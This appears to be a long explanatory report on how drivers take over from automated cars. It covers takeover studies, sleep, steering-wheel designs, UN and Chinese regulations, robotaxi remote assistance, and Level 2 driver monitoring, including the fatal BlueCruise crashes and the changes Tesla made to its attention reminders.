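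Shi and Bengler (2022) also tested takeovers in a real vehicle, in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*. Thirty-six members of the public sat at the wheel of a Volkswagen van on a test track and believed that it was driving itself through a traffic jam at up to 60 km/h. A second driver was steering from the back, behind a tinted window, and none of the participants guessed this. They spent about 15 minutes on each of three tasks: watching a nature documentary on a laptop, reading a text and typing a summary on the same laptop, and playing Tetris on a tablet. When the car in front sped away, the van asked them to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

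They took an average of 7.0 seconds after the film, 6.8 after reading and typing, and 5.7 after Tetris. Shi and Bengler had predicted that times would be shortest after Tetris because, like driving, it requires people to follow moving objects and respond to them. But Tetris was also the only activity on a tablet, and a laptop may take longer to put away. The kind of thinking an activity required made little difference in the meta-analysis, so the device could account for much of the difference here.

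Eight of the 94 recorded takeovers lasted more than 10 seconds, and the longest took 14.6 seconds. Four of them followed the film. These times are long partly because the road ahead looked clear when the request came, so nothing seemed urgent. But in the last round, the car in front then swerved aside and revealed an inflatable car in the lane. One participant would have hit it if the hidden driver had not intervened.

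The videos also show problems that takeover time doesn't measure. In 13 of the 28 cases with usable video, in at least one takeover, the driver switched off the automation and then adjusted the seat, turned off the interior light, or avoided the obstacle without looking at the next lane. One of these drivers was a 27-year-old student who had been typing on a laptop in the dark and rain with the seat pushed back. The student put the laptop away and pressed the button after 6.2 seconds, a little faster than average, but then could not reach the accelerator. With one hand pulling the seat forward and the other on the wheel, the student changed lanes around the inflatable car while the seat was still sliding, and never looked in a side mirror.

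Shi's (2024) dissertation, *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, brings together the meta-analysis and two studies with a hidden driver. Shi cautions that such results can only rank activities against each other, not establish that any activity is suitable for a Level 3 car. For example, Tetris ranked first in the test-track experiment, but two of the takeovers that lasted over 10 seconds followed it.

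In a more recent simulator study, *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers listen to music, watch entertainment videos, or read news and summarise it aloud, on a motorway and in a city. Drivers took longest to take over after summarising news on the motorway and after watching videos in the city. Overall, the two activities hardly differed (d = 0.09), although the abstract names news summaries as the activity with the longest delays. Drivers took over faster after listening to music than after either. The type of road had a larger effect (d = 0.68), with slower takeovers in the city. After the researchers removed invalid data, these comparisons rested on only 12 or 13 people, so the exact ranking is not reliable.

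Both experiments nevertheless suggest that watching a film, which sounds less demanding than working, delays a takeover about as much.

### Sleep

Level 3 drivers are supposed to stay awake, but *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?* (2023) points out that people with nothing to do at the wheel will foreseeably fall asleep, whether they mean to or not. A comfortable seat makes this more likely.

An alarm can wake the driver, but people are slow and confused for a while after waking, which researchers call sleep inertia. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used brain recordings to confirm that participants were asleep before the takeover. After waking, they made errors during the takeover and drove worse afterwards. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking passengers in automated cars, summarises two studies by Wörle and others. Sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds.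 A 60-second warning seemed to be enough for a takeover, but with 15 seconds people drove significantly worse.

A three-second delay is long compared with the delays caused by reclining. For the hypothetical carmaker that gives drivers 7 seconds to take over, it would raise the share who are too late from 8% to about 32%. A car can give a minute's warning before a planned handover but not before a sudden hazard, because at 120 km/h it would have to detect the hazard 2 kilometres ahead.

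Keeping naps short may not solve the problem. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports a simulator study in which nap length had little influence on driving afterwards, while sleep depth mattered more. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, but their takeover times increased most after the lightest stage. The increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant.

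### Steering wheels that fold away or disconnect

Moving the steering wheel out of the way gives the driver room to use a laptop or stretch. *Stowable steering column*, by the supplier thyssenkrupp, describes two versions. In one, the wheel moves back toward the dashboard but still turns, and the driver can reach it by leaning forward. In the other, the wheel can retract completely into the dashboard. thyssenkrupp has tested its designs in simulators, demonstrators and test vehicles, and intends the fully stowed wheel mainly for Level 4 cars. This restriction is sensible because the driver of a Level 3 car would depend on a motor to bring back the wheel. Even the version within reach would make the driver lean forward without support, as Yang's reclined participants did.

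A decoupled wheel stays in its usual place but has no connection to the road wheels while the car drives itself. Kerschbaum, Lorenz and Bengler argue in *Highly automated driving with a decoupled steering wheel*, a study by BMW's research department and the Technical University of Munich, that a stationary wheel can be both convenient and safe for a driver who is busy with something else. It does not turn under the driver's hands or knock against a tablet. Reconnecting it is difficult if the car is in a bend, because a wheel that has stayed centred no longer matches the angle of the road wheels. The system has to correct this before the driver can steer normally.

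At least one experiment found that a moving steering wheel can improve takeovers. IEEE Spectrum's *Transforming Robotic Steering Wheel Is a Reminder That Your Car Needs You* reports a test of a wheel that changed shape when the driver had to take over. Drivers who had it performed significantly better than those with an ordinary wheel or one fitted with lights, and were better at avoiding "catastrophic road excursions", even though the transformation used up part of the time they had to react. The movement probably helped because it was hard to overlook and happened where the driver had to act. Not all other experiments with wheels of this kind have found a benefit. The result is also weak evidence about wheels that are completely out of reach, because a better warning does not help a driver who has no wheel to hold.

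Yang considered moving the wheel toward a reclined driver instead of moving the seat, but decided against it. The laboratory could not build such a wheel, and controls that move during a takeover might make steering less precise.

### The designers' case for comfort

Designers have a reasonable commercial argument for these features. A buyer who has to sit upright and watch the road gets little more from Level 3 than from a good Level 2 system. In *Changes in Non-Driving-Related Activities from Conditional to Full Automation*, Cai, Anjani and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies of what people do or would like to do in automated cars. Their team included an employee of the carmaker JLR. They say the freedom to do other things is one of the main influences on whether people would buy such a car, and argue that interiors have to change because today's seats are built for driving.

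Their figures also suggest that drivers could have much of this freedom without the riskiest features. In the Level 3 studies, listening to music and other entertainment had an average frequency of 65%, compared with 31% for watching films or similar. These averages mix surveys with experiments, so they are only a rough guide to demand. Listening leaves the hands and eyes free, so it adds little time to a takeover.

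Demand for reclining also seems to fall once people know what a takeover is like. In Yang's last experiment, 21 of the 44 participants wanted to sit more upright during the automated drive, and 13 were happy to stay as they were. Across the experiments, Yang noticed that people liked reclining less as the drive became more realistic, and especially once they had reached the system's limits. Some may have objected to the particular position Yang had chosen for them rather than to reclining itself. Still, a survey of people who have never had to take over is weak evidence of what owners will want.

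The designers also make a safety argument. A driver with nothing to do gets sleepy, so a mild activity may keep them more alert. There is good evidence that idle drivers get sleepy. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people felt sleepier, dozed off more often and reacted more slowly when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove by hand. But that comparison does not show that a film or a game would have kept them awake.

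In experiments that Shi and Bengler review in their test-track paper, people who had something to do during automated driving became less tired than people who had nothing to do. The activity had to suit the person's abilities and be reasonably stimulating, because monotonous activities made people more tired than engaging ones.

An activity delays the takeover of a driver who would otherwise have been watching the road, as the meta-analysis found, but it may prevent the longer delay and the errors that follow sleep. The harm probably outweighs the benefit on a short drive, but the benefit could well be greater on a long one. The delays come from separate experiments, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. The argument for allowing an activity is most convincing for music, conversation or an engaging game on a fixed screen. It is weaker for a long film, which keeps the eyes off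 the road and may not be stimulating enough to keep the driver awake. It does not support reclining, which Yang expects to make drivers fall asleep more easily.

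## What Level 3 rules require, and why some makers gave up Level 3

A driver in a Level 3 car may be asleep, reclined or holding a laptop when the takeover request comes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the car must do about that. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. To get a car approved, its maker has to convince a technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the approval authority, that it meets these requirements:

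| When | What the car must do | Condition this protects |
|---|---|---|
| While it drives itself | Check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available | Notice, working controls |
| At the takeover request | Give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and stop entertainment on built-in displays | Notice |
| Within 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and include one the driver can feel | Notice |
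| For at least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | Keep driving unless the driver takes over | Time |
| After that | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre | None, because the car acts in the driver's place |

### Checks on the driver

The car must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Availability is harder to detect, so the car needs at least two separate signs of it from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If they are missing, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

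With the slowest checks the regulation allows, a driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could sleep for 45 seconds before the takeover request, and for 55 seconds in total before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car is still driving itself, so the delay is dangerous mainly if the car reaches one of its limits while the driver is asleep. Makers can use faster checks, such as a camera that reacts when the driver's eyes stay closed.

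A driver can count as available without paying attention, which is consistent with the idea of Level 3. Someone watching a film, for example, qualifies because they blink and move their head. The driver must also be in "an appropriate driving position", but the sections on system safety and driver information give no maximum seatback angle or distance from the pedals. One technical service could therefore accept a seat position that another would reject.

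### What the ten seconds mean

The ten-second rule sets how long the car must wait for the driver before it starts to stop by itself. It does not guarantee ten seconds' warning before a hazard. How much warning the driver gets depends on whether the car had information about the problem in advance.

For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if nobody responds. The regulation also tells the car to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s² during this stop. At a speed of v metres per second, the shortest distance that satisfies both rules is

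warning distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), this comes to about 520 metres, and the car takes 19 seconds to cover it. At 60 km/h, it is about 200 metres and 14 seconds.

For an unplanned event, the car only has to issue the takeover request when it detects the problem. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. The average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected was 2.72 seconds, which would leave many drivers unable to avoid an obstacle that appeared at the edge of the sensors' range.

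Regulation 157 therefore does not rely on them to do so. The system itself has to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any of its permitted speeds. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react. This duty has limits. Above 60 km/h, for example, the car must try to reduce the risk of hitting a crossing pedestrian but does not have to guarantee avoiding one. Still, the regulation gives the most urgent task to the system, not to the driver as popular descriptions of Level 3 often suggest.

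### The handover itself

When the takeover request comes, entertainment on the car's displays has to stop, but a film on the driver's phone can continue. The regulation also doesn't restrict the use of a laptop on the driver's knees, although Shi and Bengler found that occupied hands delay a takeover more than occupied eyes do.

Level 3 rules do little to help the driver understand the situation on the road. The car must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel and indicate any failure that affects the system, but it does not have to tell the driver what is ahead or where the surrounding traffic is. It must also operate the wipers, lights and demister, so that the driver can at least see out.

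The rules for switching off the system are stricter. A driver who takes hold of the wheel in response gets control only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road or in the mirrors. This helps when drivers grab the wheel by reflex. But a driver can look at the road without yet understanding the situation, and can also override the system by steering or braking, or use a dedicated switch. The student in Shi and Bengler's experiment who could not reach the accelerator might have passed these checks unless the car had already detected the position of the seat.

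Drivers can override the system, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. This could protect a reclined driver who pulls on the wheel while sitting up, but it could also block a correct swerve if the system is wrong.

After a handover, the car must not switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. This keeps drivers from overestimating how much help they still have. The car may, but need not, reduce its steering support gradually, even though drivers steer unsteadily at first. The sections on safety and driver information also require no practice or training, so they do not ensure that drivers have the skill to take over.

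### The minimum risk manoeuvre

If the driver does not respond, the car has to stop with its hazard lights on. It may begin to stop at once after a severe failure, but must otherwise wait the full ten seconds. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while stopping, so that it can reach a hard shoulder, for example. A car approved only for lower speeds may stop in its lane. That is reasonable in a traffic jam, but more dangerous if the jam has cleared and other drivers are approaching quickly from behind.

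The manoeuvre compensates if any of the six conditions fails, as long as the driver does nothing. In the invented example from the section on takeover time, 2% of drivers were too late for a 10-second budget. Under this rule, their cars would begin to stop, and most of these drivers would probably be safe.

It gives much less protection from a driver who responds badly. If the vibration wakes a sleeping driver, who takes the wheel and looks at the road after eight seconds, the system can hand over control before the car begins its stop, even though the driver may still be slow and confused. A driver who sleeps through the alarm could therefore be safer than one who wakes and takes over.

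### Regulation 185: fewer fixed numbers

In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations approved Regulation 185. Unlike Regulation 157, it covers automated driving in general, including vehicles with no human fallback. It is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified its member countries that they had six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

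Regulation 185 distinguishes automated driving features that rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the twin global regulation by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that an ADSF-1 system must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop. According to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, both types must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

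The new regulation differs most from Regulation 157 in how a maker proves that a car is safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria and more on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

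The advantage of this approach for the human fallback is that a good safety case could justify a different time budget for each activity the car permits. Ten seconds may be enough for a driver listening to music but far too short for one who has been asleep. The disadvantage is that the maker chooses much of the evidence. Checking whether a warning gets stronger within four seconds takes only a stopwatch, but judging a safety case takes an expert willing to disagree with the manufacturer.

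Some governments already want to fill in the details. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They would require the car to:

- suspend any entertainment it provides only during automated driving once a handover starts;
- strengthen its warnings if the user does not respond as expected;
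- confirm that the user is physically in a position to operate the controls;
- reduce its own control gradually, and increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe;
- stop by itself if there is not enough time for a handover.

Regulation 157 already contains versions of the first two. Several governments proposed them again, which suggests that Regulation 185 leaves these points open or unclear. The others go further than Regulation 157. Checking the driver's physical position could catch a seat too far from the pedals, and a gradual handover would help with the unsteady driving that follows a takeover.

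The United Kingdom has raised a different problem with Regulation 185. Its review found that some requirements have no corresponding provision in the section on assessment. A fallback can exist only on paper if nobody assesses whether a car meets the requirements for it. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its final proposals, so cars could reach customers under the original text for several years.

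### China makes driver monitoring compulsory

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

*L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the main requirements for Level 3 systems. A system must monitor whether the driver can take over, and it must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver. Makers must tell customers clearly what the system can do, what its limits are and when the customer's role changes. Independent test organisations will examine the maker's safety processes and safety case, then run their own tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

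The independent tests matter at least as much as the monitoring. A camera that detects a sleeping driver helps only if the car then responds usefully, which is easier to check on a test track than from a document.

The standard also specifies when and how the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) says that under the February draft, a car whose driver did not respond had to stop by itself and could first move out of the way of traffic. If cars must do this to pass the tests, it would be an improvement on stopping in a live lane, which Regulation 157 still allows for slower cars.

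### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

Two of the best-known Level 3 systems disappeared from new cars just as regulators were finishing these rules. In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3, which was limited to 60 km/h. The companies cited high costs, low demand and the few situations in which customers could use the systems.

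These reasons are connected because Regulation 157 requires long-range sensors, driver monitoring, a data recorder and the ability to stop without help, and the maker has to pay for all of this even if the system works only in slow motorway traffic. A buyer whose commute includes ten minutes of suitable traffic can read for only those ten minutes, and the next day the traffic may be too fast to use the system at all.

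Both companies now concentrate on Level 2 systems. Mercedes sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which helps with steering and speed in cities and on motorways, and BMW sells assistants for motorway and city driving. These systems work in many more places than Level 3 systems and cost less to provide.

The withdrawals show that two early products were poor value for money. Neither company said it withdrew because people cannot serve as a fallback, though the withdrawals are sometimes taken as proof of that. Both companies still rely on people, since Level 2 depends on constant monitoring by the driver, which Bainbridge argued people do badly. The change is arguably a step backward for the human fallback, unless the Level 2 car is very good at keeping its driver's attention.

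Other makers are continuing. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Volkswagen is pursuing Level 3 in China. China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher whom 蔺 quotes, expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use there between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Ji made this forecast when a new standard came out, and the German experience is a reason for caution. But a system that works at normal motorway speeds would remove one of the main complaints about the German products.

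### The argument for skipping Level 3

Some engineers conclude from the research on takeovers that makers should skip Level 3, build Level 4 cars, and say openly that these cars need no driver. They reason that if people who are busy with something else cannot reliably take over, the car has to cope when they don't.

How good this argument is depends on a comparison that it usually leaves out. Let q be the share of takeover requests that drivers answer, h the chance of a crash after a driver takes over, and s the chance of a crash when the car stops by itself. Then

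risk per request = qh + (1 − q)s

A car with no human fallback always stops, so its risk is s. A driver makes the car safer only if h, the risk of a human takeover, is smaller than s. The share of requests that drivers answer affects only the size of the difference. If one in 1,000 takeovers ended in a crash but only one in 5,000 automatic stops did, asking a driver who always responds would lead to a crash five times as often as stopping automatically.

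Which of the two risks is greater depends on the situation. An alert driver who takes over before a motorway exit, with 19 seconds' warning, is probably safer than a car that stops on the motorway, but a driver who has just woken up in heavy rain is probably more dangerous. This is a reason to keep the driver for planned handovers and leave sudden hazards to the car, roughly as Regulation 157 does, rather than to abolish Level 3.

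The formula also treats s as fixed, but s depends on how much the maker invests in it. A company that can name the driver as its fallback has less reason to pay for a car that can reach the hard shoulder by itself than a company that has publicly promised to manage without a driver. This seems to me the better argument for skipping Level 3, because it holds even if most drivers take over well.

The main objection is that a useful Level 4 car is much harder to engineer, because it has to handle nearly everything that a Level 3 car can pass to its driver. A Level 4 car that stopped at every unclear lane marking would technically need no driver, but nobody would buy it, and it would endanger the traffic behind. Makers who cannot yet build a useful Level 4 car must choose between Level 3 and Level 2, which both depend on a person.

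For those who can, the legal obstacles are shrinking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out how fully automated vehicles can get approval. Alongside Regulation 185, the UN forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or other traditional driver controls, where nobody can claim that the passenger was the fallback.

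### Robotaxis and the people who help them remotely

Robotaxis come closest to what the argument recommends. They carry passengers without a driver, but people still support them remotely. A UK paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) distinguishes several kinds of support. In remote driving, a person elsewhere drives the vehicle. In remote assistance, the person only supplies information, such as whether a blocked lane is passable, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. Staff may also monitor a fleet or disable its automated driving.

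Remote assistance avoids some of the problems of a Level 3 takeover. The vehicle can usually slow down or stop while it waits, and the assistant is at work, awake and looking at a screen. Assistants answer questions from vehicles every day, so they are less likely to lose the skill. But assistants see only what the cameras and the connection provide, and one person may have to help many vehicles.

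A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of the robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the streets. Waymo explained afterward that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at the same time that some vehicles had to wait for an answer, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would adapt them and give its vehicles better information about power cuts.

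The account comes from the company itself, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 20 assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If every vehicle asks for help once an hour, about eight assistants are busy on average, and hardly any vehicle has to wait. If a power cut makes every vehicle ask once every two minutes, 500 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer only 40. Answering all of them would take 250 assistants.

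Each Level 3 car has its own driver as a fallback, whereas remote assistants are shared across a fleet. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will therefore have too few assistants when an event affects the whole fleet. Testing vehicles one at a time would not reveal the shortage, even if every assistant answered perfectly within 30 seconds.

The argument for skipping Level 3 still holds after the power cut. A vehicle that stops and waits is in much less danger than one that hands control to a confused driver at 130 km/h, and Level 4 does not guarantee an uninterrupted journey. But the second half of the argument, that the maker should say openly whether the system needs people, also applies to robotaxis. Their passengers do not have to take over, but other road users depend on somebody responding in time, especially if a stopped vehicle is blocking a junction or an ambulance.

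Some Chinese cities regulate the number of staff directly. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per test or demonstration vehicle, or one for up to three vehicles with approval. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the operator has to send somebody to it within 15 minutes. The document's author compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative. At one officer for every three vehicles, the invented fleet would have 333 people, which is enough for the 250 it needs in the power cut but about 40 times as many as it needs on a normal day. Employing that many would remove much of the financial advantage of having no drivers.

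A cheaper solution is a vehicle that needs less help or can clear the junction before waiting for it. Proposals for Regulation 185 have similar aims. The UK paper suggests possible requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive, and the European Commission has proposed that makers prepare a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

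## Attention reminders in cars that the driver must watch

Mercedes and BMW gave up Level 3 in favour of Level 2 systems, which steer, brake and in some cars change lanes while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 2 car may fail to detect an obstacle and drive towards it without warning, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving these systems, keeps the driver responsible for the vehicle at all times.

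Partly automated driving gives the driver some comfort but requires the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. Carmakers try to compensate by monitoring drivers and reminding them to watch the road when their attention seems to lapse.

### How a car checks on its driver

One method is to measure the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel and show a reminder if there is none for a set time. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, that time is 15 seconds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Other systems have been more lenient. On a trip that ended in a crash in Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on. A force sensor also cannot detect whether the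 driver is looking at the road or at a phone.

Cameras measure attention more directly. In BlueCruise, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. The driver counts as attentive only when looking at the windscreen. After 5 seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a message on the instrument display, with a chime unless they are already looking at that display. The alerts then escalate to a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h or stops.

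Some makers lock inattentive drivers out of the system. Tesla gives drivers a "strikeout" for not paying attention. Autoevolution reports that drivers with five strikeouts lose access for a week to Autopilot and to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's more capable Level 2 system.

Each of these checks has blind spots:

| What the car measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Force on the steering wheel | Eyes on a phone; a weight in place of a hand |
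| Direction of the gaze | A phone held in line with the road; a photograph in front of the lens |
| Eyelids | Closed eyes behind sunglasses; a tired driver whose eyes are still open |
| Unsteady steering | Drowsiness while the car does the steering |

Ford's drowsiness detection system infers drowsiness from unsteady steering, so it works only when the driver steers by hand. It does not work while the driver supervises BlueCruise, which makes people sleepier than steering does, and Ford did not design the separate BlueCruise camera to detect drowsiness.

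No sensor in the table can detect a driver who looks at the road without taking it in. The regulation's introduction, by UNECE, acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot yet assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. The driver's mind may be wandering, or the driver may see a stopped car and assume that the system will brake for it, a danger that NTSB also describes. A reminder to watch the road does not help in the second case, because the driver is already watching it but misunderstands what the system can do.

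### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 116 km/h and killed both of their drivers. The NTSB found no sign that either Ford or its driver had braked or steered to avoid the collision. In both cases a vehicle in front had just swerved aside, much as in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, except that the Ford drivers were supposed to be watching.

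The cars failed to slow down partly because of a design choice. Ford programmed its adaptive cruise control not to respond, above 105 km/h, to vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, because the car might otherwise brake suddenly for a road sign or a bridge. Automatic emergency braking was on, but the company told investigators that it would not expect the current technology to recognise a stationary car in such conditions. In each car, the driver was therefore the only reliable protection, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention either limit.

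The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Any glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the 5-second timer, so the software classed him as attentive. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

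A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds could have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without an alert. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or whose shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver might well have received another warning. But on a literal reading, a driver could still spend about four fifths of the time looking away in short glances, by looking ahead for 2 seconds whenever the total approached 10.

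The driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk and driving far above the 72 km/h limit in a work zone, so weak monitoring was only one of several problems. A photo from the car's camera 2 seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position with a phone, the software consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the windscreen, because the camera cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the glass.

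NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to avoid the crash and had relied too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford's system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight. It also urged the US road safety agency, NHTSA, to require this of all new Level 2 cars. According to Shepardson, Ford replied that one of the drivers had been impaired by alcohol and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Unlike NTSB, which can only recommend changes, NHTSA can enforce them, but its own investigation of the crashes was still open in April 2026, according to ArcaMax.

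### How Tesla relaxed its reminders

Carmakers have a commercial reason to issue fewer reminders. Hands-free BlueCruise, for example, is a subscription service, so drivers who find the alerts annoying can cancel. Warnings can be frequent. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers whose system required hands on the wheel got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed.

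The pressure to reduce reminders is easiest to see at Tesla. In April 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was gradually reducing the "nag" to hold the steering wheel (Insurance Journal, 2023). That summer, NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to provide information about a setting that apparently let owners use Autopilot for long periods without any prompt to touch the wheel.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update because Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, but this does not show that it worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings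 began before and after the update. The agency also knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It had just finished reviewing 956 earlier crashes, and The Washington Times (2024) quotes its finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Tesla then reduced the steering-wheel prompts further. Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.9.5 (FSD 12.4)* (2024) reproduces release notes from May 2024, under which FSD relies mainly on the cabin camera while it can see the driver's eyes clearly. The prompts return if the driver looks away, wears sunglasses or sits in dim light. A camera checks attention better than a force sensor does, so the change was not simply a relaxation. But a driver whose hands are on their knees needs longer to reach the wheel, so a careful designer would check hands as well as eyes.

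The same update weakened the lockout, because each strikeout now expires after a week without another. A driver who got a strikeout every eight days could accumulate about 45 in a year without losing access.

In August 2025, Tesla announced an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention". It had also introduced a message that suggested FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. Topka (2025), who headed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company how this fitted with its manuals, which require an attentive driver at all times. A drowsy driver may be safer with FSD than without it for the next few minutes, as Tesla could argue. But the message offers drivers an alternative to stopping for a rest, and it recommends a system that needs supervision to people who are becoming too drowsy to supervise it.

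Musk went further at a shareholder meeting in November, where TeslaMagz reports he promised to let drivers text within a month or two, after a look at the safety statistics. On 4 December a user on X asked whether the latest version of FSD already allowed it. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that texting at the wheel was still illegal. Texting occupies the eyes, hands and mind, so a driver who is texting is hardly supervising the car.

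NHTSA has responded mainly with investigations. One concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD and covers 2,882,566 vehicles, according to PBS. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information for this investigation, including whether the system adequately warns drivers of what it is about to do. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA (2026) extended another investigation, into poor visibility, to about 3.2 million cars. It is examining whether FSD detects that it can no longer see well enough and warns the driver appropriately.

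Some drivers have stopped watching the road altogether. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Owners fool the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while FSD is on told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." A few dozen videos can't show how common this is among millions of cars, but they do show that drivers can defeat the monitoring.

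Two months later, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal filings to report further deaths. A system can be on during a crash without causing it, and the public records are too heavily redacted to show whether it did.

### Whether reminders change behaviour

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has studied how drivers respond to reminders over time. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that escalating reminders, which combine several kinds of signal, were very effective at changing what drivers did. But drivers also learned how the reminders worked. The longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped.

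Reminders therefore shorten each lapse but don't necessarily keep people attentive between reminders. They are probably still worthwhile, because crash risk grows the longer a driver's attention wanders. But as IIHS points out, lapses eventually become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. The San Antonio driver's last 5 seconds are an example.

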